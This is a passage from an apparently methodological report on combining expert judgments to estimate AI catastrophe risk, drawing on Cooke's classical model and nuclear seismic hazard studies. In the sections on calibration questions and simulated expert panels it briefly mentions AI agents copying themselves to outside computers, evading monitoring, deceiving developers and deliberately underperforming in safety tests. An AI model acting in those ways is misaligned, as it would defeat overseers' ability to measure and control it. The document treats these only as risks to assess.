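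For each question, an expert gives three numbers. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the 5th percentile, an even chance that it is below the 50th, and a 95% chance that it is below the 95th. These numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert judges uncertainty perfectly, the true values should fall into the bins, over many questions, in these shares:

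p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)

The analyst compares p with s, the shares that actually fell into each bin. The measure of the mismatch is relative entropy, which is zero when the two sets of shares are identical and grows as they diverge:

I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁ ÷ p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂ ÷ p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃ ÷ p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄ ÷ p₄)

An empty bin contributes nothing. With N questions, 2N × I(s, p) roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom if the expert's percentiles are right. The statistical accuracy score is the probability that an expert whose percentiles are right would get a mismatch at least this large by chance. A score near zero therefore means that chance is a poor explanation for the mismatch.

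Suppose two experts answer ten questions:

| | Below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | 2N × I | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | – | – |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.01 | 0.0018 |

For expert A, the relative entropy is 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.05) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.45) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.45) = 0.0749, and multiplying by 2 × 10 gives 1.50. Six of the ten true values fell outside expert B's ranges, which were supposed to miss only one in ten. B may still know as much about the subject as A.

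Experts could do well on this score by giving very wide ranges, so the model also scores informativeness. For each question, the analyst takes an interval that covers every expert's answers and the truth, and adds a margin at both ends. The expert's percentiles cut this interval into four pieces. If w₁ to w₄ are the widths of the pieces as shares of the whole, and the comparison is with someone who thinks every value in the interval equally likely, the score for that question is:

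p₁ ln(p₁ ÷ w₁) + p₂ ln(p₂ ÷ w₂) + p₃ ln(p₃ ÷ w₃) + p₄ ln(p₄ ÷ w₄)

On an interval from 0 to 1,000, percentiles of 400, 500 and 600 score 1.15. Halving the range, to 450, 500 and 550, raises the score to 1.76. The expert's informativeness is the average of these scores over all the questions.

The weight is the product of the two scores, provided the accuracy score reaches a cutoff, α:

weight = accuracy × informativeness if accuracy ≥ α, and zero otherwise

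*Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* explains how the analyst sets the cutoff, α. The analyst scores the weighted panel on the calibration questions as if it were one more expert, and picks the α that gives the panel the highest combined score. This often leaves good experts with no weight, because a smaller group already covers what they know.

Suppose expert B's ranges are narrower than A's, so B has an informativeness score of 2 and A has a score of 1. A's weight is then 0.68 and B's is 0.0036, which gives A 99.5% of the influence and B 0.5%, even without a cutoff. Accuracy typically affects the weights far more than informativeness does, because informativeness scores rarely differ by much, while the best and worst accuracy scores in a real panel usually differ by a factor of 10,000 or more.

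Ten questions are only a rough test, however. An expert whose ranges contained all ten true values would score 0.55, although ranges that never miss are probably too wide. In *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, Nane and Cooke (2024) accept that the chi-square approximation is not very good with so few questions and can detect only large differences between experts, but they say the differences usually are large.

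### Combining ranges instead of guesses

The classical model combines the experts' answers by averaging their probabilities, not the ends of their ranges. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a value lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends of their ranges would give 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts think is very unlikely to contain the value. Averaging the probabilities keeps some probability on both experts' ranges.

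The correct answer to the beef question was 200 samples. The average of the 48 experts' middle estimates was 533, but the middle of their combined distribution was close to 200, with or without performance weights.

Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, argues that single-number forecasts should not be combined at all. Using decades of expert forecasts with known answers, he found that the errors are fat-tailed, meaning very large errors are fairly common. If nine experts expect losses of $1 billion and the tenth expects $1 trillion, the average is about $101 billion. Adding experts doesn't stabilize the average, because another extreme answer eventually turns up. Larger and more diverse panels therefore made single-number forecasts worse, but they helped when the experts gave probability distributions.

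This is a serious concern for estimates of AI harm, since deaths, dollars and numbers of attackers have no natural upper limit. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so a single extreme answer can't distort their average as much. But an assessor who asks each expert only for a best guess of the damage lacks the information needed to combine their answers.

### How well the weights have worked

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, gathered 49 studies done since 2006, in which 530 experts answered 580 calibration questions on subjects from airport safety to invasive carp. Only 140 of the experts would have passed a conventional test of statistical accuracy at the 5% level, but most studies had one or two who would have.

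The researchers tested whether good scores carry over to new questions by setting the weights using about 80% of each study's calibration questions and testing them on the rest. They repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, which would happen about once in five million times if the two methods were equally good.

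The improvement came from narrower ranges. On the held-back questions, the average accuracy score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, where a perfect judge would average 0.5. Using performance weights therefore makes the answer more precise but slightly less accurate. This is often worthwhile, but less so for catastrophes, where being wrongly confident can be worse than being vague.

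Cooke and colleagues also compared the middle estimates that different methods produced. Averaging the experts' middle estimates gave errors 1.46 times as large as combining their full distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as weighting those distributions by performance. Combining full distributions therefore cut the error by about 32%, and weighting the experts by performance cut the remaining error by only about 12%. An assessor with no time to write calibration questions can still get most of this benefit by asking experts for ranges and combining the resulting distributions with equal weights.

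Critics have doubted the weights from early on. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) asked whether the method rewards experts for honesty on each question, and how it performs on questions not used to set the weights. Cooke (2008) wrote in reply that Clemen believed performance weights had no significant advantage on those unused questions.

The results from the 49 studies answer much, but not all, of the second criticism. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) acknowledge that a true test on new questions is rarely possible, because the quantities assessors care about usually stay unknown for decades. Researchers have mostly shown that performance on some calibration questions predicts performance on others.

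Whether experts answer honestly matters more when they have a cause. The scoring rule rewards honesty only on the calibration questions, where experts get the best long-run score by stating what they believe. Nobody scores their answers about catastrophe, so an expert who wants AI development stopped, or left alone, could answer ten calibration questions honestly, earn a large weight, and then exaggerate or understate the risk of catastrophe.

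Later critics suspected that differences between experts were mostly noise, such as tiredness or an unlucky choice of questions. To test this, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, creating imaginary experts who each had a random mix of the panel's answers. If the experts didn't differ in skill, the real panel's average accuracy should have been above the 95th percentile of the shuffled results in about 2.5 of the 49 studies, but it was above it in 20.

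This is strong evidence that some experts judge uncertainty better than others. Cooke and colleagues go too far in concluding that equal weighting must therefore be inferior. Even when experts differ in skill, an equal average can do just as well, because one expert's overestimates can cancel another's underestimates. Cooke and colleagues also estimate that about a fifth of the panels may have no real differences between experts, and an assessor can't easily tell whether a new panel is one of those.

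### A test case with a disputed mechanism

Most calibration studies concern subjects whose basic workings are fairly well understood. The closest study to the AI problem is a 2018 elicitation on ice sheets by the glaciologist Jonathan Bamber, Cooke and others. Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on ground below sea level. Some glaciologists think that warm water could set off a self-reinforcing retreat, or that tall ice cliffs could collapse under their own weight. Others doubt that these processes would be fast enough to matter much this century.

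The experts gave 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for snow accumulation, meltwater runoff and the discharge of ice into the sea. They did this for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica at four dates from 2050 to 2300, under a low and a high path of warming. They didn't have to agree on the mechanisms first, because they were all estimating the same physical quantities. An expert who thought a rapid collapse was possible could give a high 95th percentile for discharge, so a dispute about mechanism could show up as a wider range.

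Twenty experts answered 16 calibration questions, and Nane and Cooke publish where each true value fell in each expert's distribution. Their table implies that one expert's 90% ranges missed four of the 16 true values, which gives an accuracy score of about 0.4. Another expert's ranges missed at least nine, which gives a score of at most 0.0001. If the calibration questions are a fair test, these two experts clearly should not have equal influence.

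Weighting experts by their accuracy cannot correct an error they all share. On one question, the true value was at or above the 95th percentile given by 18 of the 20 experts, so nearly all of them had guessed far too low. Nane and Cooke calculate that differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in where the true values fell in the experts' distributions, while differences between experts explained less than 2%. The 2% figure understates differences in skill, because an expert who is far too high half the time and far too low the other half has the same average position as a perfect one. But the 55% figure is a measure of how much of the error was shared. If AI experts all rely on the same few papers and the same intuitions, even the best-scoring expert may be wrong in the same direction as the rest.

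The weights were also unstable. Cooke and colleagues recalculated them for each of the 560 possible ways to leave out three of the 16 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100% of the total. Cooke and colleagues say that such tests support the general method but not any particular set of weights.

In at least one case, weighting experts by their accuracy made little difference. The performance-weighted estimate of sea-level rise by 2050 under high warming was close to the equally weighted one, at about 120 millimetres. The method can work despite a disputed mechanism when both sides' estimates overlap. Nobody will know for a long time whether it gave the right weight to the glaciologists who feared a collapse.

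### Whether the skill carries over to AI catastrophe

Someone assessing AI risk would face a problem before choosing any weights. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* points out that the evidence for performance weights comes from measurable quantities, such as volumes and counts, and not from the probabilities of single events. The question "Will AI cause human extinction by 2100?" has a yes-or-no answer, so there is no 5th percentile for experts to estimate.

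Testing how well people judge small probabilities also takes a great many questions. Suppose an expert gives each of 100 unrelated events a 1% chance, when the real chance is 0.1%. Probably none of them will happen. But there would be a 37% chance of that even if the expert were right, so the result is hardly any evidence that the expert's probabilities are ten times too high.

An assessor can partly solve this problem by asking about quantities instead of events. Cooke and colleagues recommend describing a measurement that would be possible in principle, even if nobody can make it in practice. For example, "Will an AI agent escape?" could become "Of 1,000 companies running a given agent with given safeguards, how many would find within a year that it had copied itself to an outside computer?" Experts can give percentiles for that number, and the assessor can look for calibration questions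 that resemble the question, such as how often agents got past the monitoring in last year's security exercises.

A harder problem is that questions with known answers may test the wrong skill. For AI, the easiest such questions to write are about progress, such as next year's benchmark scores or the cost of running a model. Superforecasters did worse than AI experts on the forecasts that Todd scored, so weighting people by those scores would shift influence towards the AI experts, and probably towards people who worry more about AI.

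Weighting experts by how well they predict benchmark scores would be reasonable for a question about timing. But the sceptical and concerned groups in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues disagreed mostly about mechanism, and skill at predicting benchmark scores is a poor guide to who is right about that.

The arithmetic of the weights makes this worse. Take one expert from each camp, with the groups' final median estimates of 0.12% and 20%, and treat the panel's answer as a weighted average:

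| Weights | Panel's estimate |
|---|---|
| Equal | 10.1% |
| Sceptical expert scores like expert A, concerned expert like expert B | 0.2% |
| Concerned expert scores like expert A, sceptical expert like expert B | 19.9% |

The estimate changes about ninetyfold depending on who did better on ten questions that may have nothing to do with the dispute. With the ice sheets, the calibration questions and the forecasts at least concerned the same physical system. With AI, performance weights could settle an argument about mechanism by testing people on something else, and the resulting single figure would look like the product of a rigorous procedure.

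Weighting experts by their accuracy is much safer when they agree on the mechanism. Once a panel accepts that criminals will use AI to write phishing messages, calibration questions about past attacks are a fair test of who can estimate how many future ones will succeed. For loss of control, an assessor could use test scores to compare experts within the group that accepts power-seeking as a mechanism, and within the group that rejects it, but not to choose between the groups. The scores would also give each group a reason to take its overconfident members less seriously.

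### Language models as stand-in experts

Good panels are slow and expensive. A three-round Delphi study typically takes three or four months, and a US study of the risks at five nuclear plants needed several hundred experts over several years. Some researchers have therefore tried using language models to simulate the experts.

SaferAI used simulated experts for eight of the nine scenarios in its cyber study. Murray and colleagues gave an AI model detailed profiles of five security specialists, such as the leader of a team that stages mock attacks, and averaged the five answers. They checked that the estimates rose with the difficulty of the tasks AI could do and changed sensibly when attackers or defences were stronger. The simulated experts were more pessimistic than the human experts about how much criminals would gain from an AI that had mastered a set of hacking competition puzzles.

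In a more thorough test, Lorenz and Fritz (2026, *Scalable Delphi*) asked panels of five simulated experts to predict how often AI agents would succeed at hacking tasks, given the results of other agents. The two main models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were off by about five percentage points on average, while guessing the average of the other agents gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The models lost most of this ability when the researchers hid the agents' and benchmarks' names, so they were drawing on knowledge of the agents and not just on patterns in the numbers.

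They then repeated three studies that had used human experts. In one, on malware, two human panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, and GPT-5.1 was within 5 points of one of them. The simulated panels did worse on questions about numbers of attackers and the distant future. For sea-level rise by 2050 under high warming, both models gave a middle estimate of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human figure. Their estimates for 2300 differed by a factor of 2.6.

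An assessor can rerun a simulated panel every time a question turns out to be unclear, which few assessors could do with a human panel. In the ransomware study, both models' estimates of ransom payments were far too low. Their written reasoning showed that most of the simulated experts had included victims who pay nothing in their averages, though the question was only about those who pay. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question and ran it again, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human ones.

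But five personas can't be treated as five separate experts. After one round of feedback, personas running on the same model differed by only 0.5 percentage points, while the same persona on different models still differed by 4.4. Agreement within a simulated panel is therefore almost useless for judging how uncertain the answer is. The panellists' plausible ranges contained the truth only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz suggest judging uncertainty by the spread of first answers and the disagreement between models instead.

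Language models learn from text that human experts wrote, so a model that agrees with a human panel may be repeating the panel's assumptions. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that two methods can agree and both be wrong. On a disputed mechanism, a model can argue fluently for either side, and the probability it gives may depend on which side published more or on how its developer trained it to talk about AI risk. Treating that probability as another expert's forecast would count some of the same arguments twice.

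Asking AI models about loss of control is also circular. An assessor who asks a model how likely AI systems are to deceive their developers is relying on the model's honesty, which is itself in question. The evidence given to the model may also depend on AI systems' honesty. Murray and colleagues warn that if AI systems deliberately underperform in safety tests, every risk estimate based on those tests will be too low. Asking several models from different companies would reveal some errors, but not ones that all the models share.

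These objections are much weaker for a question such as how many phishing messages a criminal group can send in a week. An assessor could reasonably use simulated panels to estimate hundreds of such numbers, check a sample against human experts, and reserve the experts' limited time for the steps where the mechanism is disputed.

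## Weighting rival explanations when experts hold different theories

Calibration questions can show which experts judge uncertainty well, but not whose theory is right. An assessor whose experts hold different theories still has to decide how much weight to give each theory. Earthquake engineers have faced this problem since the 1980s, and their first large attempt to solve it produced two very different answers for the same nuclear reactors.

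### Two studies of the same reactors

A major earthquake struck Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886. Nobody understood its cause well enough to say whether another could strike elsewhere on the east coast, and in 1982 the US Geological Survey advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to investigate. The commission paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to estimate the hazard at all 69 reactor sites east of the Rocky Mountains, and recommended that the nuclear industry do its own study. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) did one covering 56 of the same sites.

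Both groups used probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, which estimates the yearly chance that shaking at a site will exceed a given strength. The analyst needs to know how often earthquakes of each size happen nearby and how much the shaking fades with distance. Livermore asked 11 experts about the earthquakes and five about the shaking, then calculated the hazard for every pairing of experts. EPRI put its earthquake specialists into six teams, and its own analysts chose and weighted three models of shaking.

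The two studies ranked the sites in much the same order, but Livermore's mean hazard estimates were consistently higher. A 1997 review by the National Research Council described the original gap between the means as "orders of magnitude".

The medians were much closer. The Department of Energy's *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves* (1992) compared the two studies' median estimates of the yearly chance of shaking above 0.2g, a fifth of the acceleration due to gravity. At the typical site, Livermore's figure divided by EPRI's was:

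| Sites | With Livermore's shaking expert 5 | Without expert 5 |
|---|---|---|
| All nuclear sites | 1.67 | 1.06 |
| Built on rock | 1.75 | 1.02 |
| Built on soil | 1.68 | 1.24 |

One person therefore accounted for most of the typical gap between the medians. The Department of Energy called Livermore's results "extremely sensitive" to this expert's input, particularly on rock. Both groups' programs gave similar results when investigators ran them with identical inputs, so software errors did not cause the gap.

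The means were even more sensitive to extreme answers. At the Savannah River site in South Carolina, Livermore's simulation produced 2,750 possible hazard curves. The highest curve accounted for 13% of the mean, and the highest 21 accounted for about half. The highest curve implied shaking above 0.25g about once every eight years, which is hard to reconcile with the region's quiet seismic history.

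As an interim answer, the Department of Energy recommended using the median curves from both studies and leaving out expert 5. This gave sensible-looking numbers, but it is an uncomfortable precedent because people removed an expert after seeing how his or her answers affected the result. A median also hardly changes when a minority, such as one expert in five, has noticed a real danger.

### Asking the same experts a better question

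Livermore went back to its experts in 1992 and 1993. As Sobel, in *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites*, explains, part of the trouble came from how the original questionnaires had asked about earthquake frequency. The number of earthquakes usually falls with magnitude according to a simple rule:

log₁₀ N = a − b × m

N is the expected number of earthquakes of magnitude m or more per year. The experts had given values for a and b and said how uncertain they were about each.

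An expert's best guesses might be a = 4 and b = 1. The formula then gives ten earthquakes a year of at least magnitude 3, and one of at least magnitude 7 every thousand years. If the expert thinks b might be as low as 0.8, keeping a at 4 gives an earthquake of at least magnitude 7 about every 40 years. But it also gives 40 earthquakes a year of at least magnitude 3, which local records could easily rule out. An expert who lowers b usually has to lower a as well, and asking about the two uncertainties separately misses that connection.

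In the new interviews, Livermore showed the experts the earthquake records and asked directly how many earthquakes they expected at two magnitudes. The experts' preferred values hardly changed, but their ranges became much narrower. The mean hazard at 0.2g fell by a factor of 5 to 30, and the gap with EPRI shrank to what the National Research Council called "small factors".

This is strong evidence that the method of questioning had caused much of the gap. However, Livermore also held a workshop on the latest research before asking about shaking again. The new answers lowered the mean hazard by up to a factor of ten at some sites, and some of that reduction may have come from new science.

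Someone assessing AI risk could easily repeat the mistake. If a panel gives separate ranges for how capable AI systems will be and how well they will evade monitoring, a simulation that draws from each range independently will include weak systems that evade every safeguard, even if no expert on the panel believes such systems are possible.

### Separating advocates from evaluators

In 1993 the Department of Energy, EPRI and the regulator set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). Some sponsors had wanted it to settle which study was correct, but the committee decided to recommend a better procedure for future studies. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) concluded that differences between such studies came more from procedure than from science.

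Their remedy starts by separating roles that scientists often mix. A proponent argues for one theory, an evaluator judges how credible each theory is, and a resource expert supplies specific knowledge, such as a map of local faults. The same person can fill different roles at different stages, but everyone has to know which role that person is filling.

A named integrator, either one person or a small team, then combines the judgments and takes responsibility for the result. Budnitz and colleagues found that responsibility in earlier studies had been spread so thinly that nobody was clearly accountable for the result, and some experts complained that the method of combining their views was a "black box". The integrator's job is to represent the range of informed opinion rather than choose one theory.

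The amount of work depends on how contentious and important an issue is:

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The integrator reads the literature and weights the models |
| 2 | The integrator also talks to proponents and resource experts |
| 3 | The integrator also brings them together to debate |
| 4 | A panel of evaluators gives judgments, and the integrator runs the discussion and combines them |

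One project can use different levels for different issues. In an example from Budnitz and colleagues, engineers are checking a large bridge in Illinois, and a geologist claims that big earthquakes strike the area every 250 to 500 years. The integrator might hold workshops on that claim and settle the other issues from the literature.

After hearing and questioning the proponents, each expert on a Level 4 panel gives a personal best estimate and a range. Each then estimates what the whole community of specialists would say if all of them had the same information and had taken part in the same discussions. An expert can reasonably give a personal estimate well below the community's and defend both.

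The panel can agree that a particular spread of probabilities fairly represents the expert community's views without agreeing about earthquakes. Budnitz and colleagues found this kind of agreement much easier to achieve. If the panel can't agree even on the spread, the integrator normally gives the experts equal weight. This is appropriate only if the experts have seen the same evidence, are equally credible and together form a fair sample of the community. Independent reviewers watch the process from early on, while there is still time to correct it.

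Sometimes it makes more sense to vary a theory's weight from case to case than to fix it. Many ground-motion experts, for example, trust different models at different earthquake magnitudes and distances. An AI integrator might give the power-seeking theory little weight for a system that can work alone for ten minutes, and far more for one that can run a research programme for months.

### Similar weights from experts who disagreed

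The committee tested its ideas at two workshops on ground motion. Even after long discussions, the experts disagreed about which single model they would use. But when they spread weights over the range of models, their weights were "remarkably similar".

Asking experts only for their favourite model can make them look further apart than they are. For example, three experts might divide 100 points among three models as 40–35–25, 35–40–25 and 35–25–40. Each has a different favourite, but no model's score varies by more than 15 points.

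AI assessors should ask their panels the same question, but they should expect less agreement. The ground-motion experts were predicting a quantity that instruments can measure, and they could compare their models with shared records. The sceptical and concerned groups in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues stayed far apart on the probability of catastrophe, though their weights on the underlying theories might have been closer.

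Asking for the views of the informed community is also harder in AI, because people disagree about who belongs to it. Superforecasters, machine-learning researchers and AI safety specialists would each give different answers. Even if an expert describes one group's views accurately, those views could still be wrong.

### One expert in five

Budnitz and colleagues define an outlier as an expert whose interpretation is far from the rest of the panel's and who cannot support it with solid data or reasoning. In one earlier study, an expert gave a 100% probability to earthquakes of the highest possible intensity throughout the northwestern United States.

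On a panel of five, equal weighting gives one expert with an outlying view 20% of the influence. If only one in a hundred specialists would agree with that expert, a weight of 1% represents the community better. Suppose the outlier puts the yearly chance of severe shaking at 1 in 10 and everyone else puts it at 1 in 10,000. Cutting the outlier's weight from 20% to 1% lowers the weighted mean from about 2% to 0.11%.

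This is easier to defend than deleting expert 5, because the integrator doesn't have to declare anyone wrong. But it weights views by how many experts hold them rather than by the arguments for them, so a lone specialist who has found a real flaw in the common view would also get 1%. The other panellists also help judge whether an expert's reasoning is solid, which gives a majority some power to have a minority treated as outliers.

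The rule also favours low estimates. Budnitz and colleagues see no need to reduce an expert's weight if doing so would hardly change the answer, and an unusually low estimate hardly changes a mean. An integrator who follows this advice will challenge unusually high estimates but not low ones. Experts at both extremes should have to defend their reasoning, especially in AI, where an error in either direction could do serious harm. The committee's advice to agree in advance on the grounds for removing a panellist is much better, because nobody can then invent a rule to exclude an inconvenient result.

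Neither AI camp is an outlier under the committee's definition. Each has many members and has published detailed arguments, so an assessor can't use this rule to choose between them.

### Logic trees

A logic tree is a diagram used to include expert disagreement in a calculation. Each fork represents a disputed question, and each branch represents a possible answer. The analyst gives every branch a weight, and the weights at each fork add up to 1. The analyst then calculates a result for every path through the tree. A path's weight is the product of the weights of its branches.

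*Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (2026) applies this earthquake method to power grids. The first fork gives a weight of 0.60 to a physics-based model and 0.40 to a separate analytical model that serves as a check. One path combines the physics-based model with the middle value for random variation (0.50), a standard assumption about how often disturbances occur (0.70) and the middle value for the effectiveness of a control (0.50). Its weight is:

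0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.105

The analyst can then report the spread of results as well as their mean. The forks represent epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance about which model is right. Aleatory uncertainty is the random variation, such as in the timing of the next earthquake, that would remain even if everyone agreed on the model.

An AI expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe may be sure of a theory that implies that chance, or may be only 50% confident in a theory that implies a 50% chance and see no risk otherwise. In the second case, an assessor who assigns 25% to the branch that assumes the theory is true will understate the expert's estimate for that branch, which is 50%.

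To avoid this, the assessor can ask each expert how likely the mechanism is to be real, and how likely catastrophe is if it is. Here are some invented answers that match the groups' starting medians of 0.1% and 25%, on the simplifying assumption that nothing else can cause a catastrophe:

| Expert | Chance that the mechanism is real | Chance of catastrophe if it is | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
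| Concerned | 50% | 50% | 25% |

These two experts disagree more about whether the mechanism exists than about how dangerous it would be, which helps in deciding what to research next.

The table also shows that the result depends on when an assessor averages. Averaging the experts' overall answers gives 12.6%. Averaging each of the first two columns and then multiplying gives 26% × 27.5%, or 7.2%. The second figure is lower because it ignores that the expert who believes in the mechanism also thinks it more dangerous. Livermore tested a similar choice in its second round and found that combining the shaking models before or after the hazard calculation made no difference, but an AI assessor can't assume the same.

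The goal of a SSHAC study is to represent the "center, body, and range" of informed views. *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2009) defines the center as roughly the median of the models, the range as the spread of credible ones, and the body as the shape of the distribution within that range. This works well if most experts are near the middle. But if an estimate of 0.1% has 51% of the weight and an estimate of 25% has the other 49%, the median is 0.1%. Moving two points of weight to the higher estimate changes the median to 25%. A center that can jump this far isn't worth reporting, so an AI assessor should describe the two clusters instead.

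### The dispute over PEGASOS and later revisions

Hanks and colleagues acknowledge that the 1997 guidelines provided no way to measure whether a study had represented the community. A panel can therefore follow every step and still have no proof that it succeeded.

The best-known dispute over the method concerned PEGASOS, a Level 4 study of Switzerland's nuclear sites completed in 2004. Its hazard estimates were higher than earlier ones. Jens-Uwe Klügel, who worked at the Gösgen nuclear plant, argued in 2005 that the procedure had let disagreement between experts inflate the estimates and that nobody had properly checked the results against Swiss earthquake history. Members of SSHAC and participants in the study published replies defending the approach.

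Klügel was right that disagreement can raise a mean even if the median stays the same. Hazard estimates often spread over several powers of ten. If they follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for such data, then:

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

where σ measures the spread of the estimates' natural logarithms. If σ is 1, the mean is 1.6 times the median. If σ is 2, it is 7.4 times the median. Defenders can reply that people who know less about a hazard really should allow for more bad possibilities. The reply holds only if the spread reflects real ignorance, and Livermore's original questionnaires show that a bad question can also widen it.

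Disagreements between rival theories can only be settled by comparing their predictions with events. *Can damage observations from the 2019 Le Teil (France) earthquake challenge ESHM20* (2024) argues for testing Europe's seismic hazard and risk models as a whole, even though scientists had already tested the components separately. However, damage from a single earthquake provides only limited evidence.

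The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a practical companion to the guidelines in 2012, based on 15 years of experience. Its second revision, *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), strengthened the advice on Level 3 studies, added guidance on Levels 1 and 2, and explained how to decide when an old study needs updating. By then, assessors had also used the process in Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan.

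The 2018 guidelines refer to the center, body and range of "technically defensible interpretations", while the 1997 version referred to the views of the informed technical community. The newer wording suits AI better because an assessor doesn't have to decide whose opinions to count. Someone must still decide which interpretations are defensible, and a sceptic and a worried specialist may disagree about that.

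### Two formulas and two answers

If an assessor insists on a single number, there are two common ways to combine the groups' starting estimates of 0.001 and 0.25. The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities. With equal weights:

P = 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.1255

The concerned group's estimate accounts for 99.6% of this total. If the sceptics lowered their estimate to one in a million, the total would still be 12.5%.

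The logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the probabilities and then rescales the result. For a yes-or-no event, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are p ÷ (1 − p):

odds = √(0.001001 × 0.3333) = 0.0183

P = 0.0183 ÷ 1.0183 = 0.018

The choice of formula changes the answer sevenfold. Different weights change it even more:

| Weight on the concerned group | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
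|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.35% | 0.11% |
| 10% | 2.6% | 0.18% |
| 50% | 12.6% | 1.8% |
| 90% | 22.5% | 15.7% |

The linear pool suits someone who thinks one of the two estimates is right but doesn't know which, with the weights as the chances of each being right. The logarithmic pool is better suited to estimates that are rough measurements of the same quantity, with errors as likely to multiply the odds by ten as to divide them by ten. That assumption is plausible when forecasters share a theory and differ in their inputs, but much less plausible when one group thinks a mechanism exists and the other doesn't. The logarithmic pool also makes the combined probability zero if any expert with a positive weight gives an estimate of zero.

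Neither result is close to either group's estimate. The linear result is about 125 times the sceptics' estimate and half the concerned group's. The logarithmic result is 18 times the sceptics' estimate and about a fourteenth of the concerned group's. An undecided outsider could sincerely believe the linear result of 12.6%, but only if they had some reason to think the two theories equally likely. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 people for each side because they disagreed, so the even split in their study doesn't provide that reason.

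### Letting evidence set the weights

Bayesian model averaging is a linear pool in which evidence adjusts the weights. The analyst gives each theory a starting weight and asks how probable it made the events that then happened:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability of the evidence under the theory

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the analyst rescales the new weights to add up to 1. The final estimate is the weighted average of the theories' predictions.

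Weighting theories by how well they predicted events can work well for moderate earthquakes. Suppose one theory predicts two per decade in a region and another predicts six, and five occur in the next decade. If earthquakes arrive at random, the probability of that count is 3.6% under the first theory and 16.1% under the second. If the theories started with equal weights, their weights are now 18% and 82%, without anyone having to judge the seismologists' expertise.

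The record for AI catastrophe is too short to change the weights much. If the concerned group's 25% probability is spread evenly over the years from 2023 to 2100, three years without a catastrophe would reduce that group's weight only from 50% to 49.7%.

Earlier warning signs could help distinguish the theories, but only if each camp says in advance how likely it thinks each sign is. The claim that AI systems tend to seek power doesn't by itself imply a probability that a particular model will copy itself in a particular test. Whether evaluators would see such behaviour by 2030 was one of the best cruxes that Rosenberg and colleagues found, but even resolving it would barely have narrowed the gap between the two groups.

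Jackson and colleagues describe a related proposal that uses Bayesian networks, diagrams of causes and effects whose probabilities an analyst can revise after new tests or incidents. This could improve estimates within a theory. But someone has to draw the arrows first, and drawing one from capability to power-seeking already adopts one side's theory. Model averaging has a similar weakness because it divides all the weight among the theories on the list. If they are all wrong, the evidence will still favour the least bad one.

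### Which camps get a branch

The argument for giving every camp a branch is that a theory left out gets a weight of zero, just as an omitted scenario does, while a small weight does little harm if the theory turns out to be wrong. But if an assessor accepts every camp that asks, a group can gain weight by splitting. If the concerned group divides into five schools with the same estimate, and each gets a branch equal to the sceptics', the linear pool rises from 12.6% to 20.9% without any new evidence.

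A camp should get its own scenario branch if it proposes a different mechanism and can defend it under questioning from people who don't share it. The accounts by Lifland and colleagues and by Kapoor and colleagues both qualify, since they disagree about whether institutions would hold back a very capable AI. If two groups expect the same takeover, one in 2028 and the other in 2035, they should share a branch with a range of dates. A group that denies that AI can write working software shouldn't get a branch, because anyone can observe AI doing this.

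Budnitz and colleagues separate the roles of proponent and evaluator, which helps when an expert refuses to consider any theory but one. Such an expert is a poor evaluator but may be an excellent proponent, able to make the strongest case for the theory to the panel without also deciding how much weight it gets.

An assessor shouldn't drop a branch just because its weight is small. A theory with a 1% weight and a 50% chance of catastrophe adds half a percentage point to the total risk, five times the sceptics' entire estimate. An assessor who gives a camp no branch should publish the reason, as the nuclear waste assessors did for the events they excluded.

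A single pooled figure is reasonable when the experts share a mechanism, or when their theories lead to such similar estimates that the weights hardly matter. Neither is true of loss of control, so the assessor should publish a result for each theory and let readers apply their own weights. Rough weights may be enough. If a regulator will tolerate a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2100, the linear pool exceeds that limit whenever the concerned group's estimate has a weight above 3.6%, so a reader who can't choose between a weight of 10% and one of 60% can still conclude that the risk is too high.

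## Choosing when no set of weights can be defended

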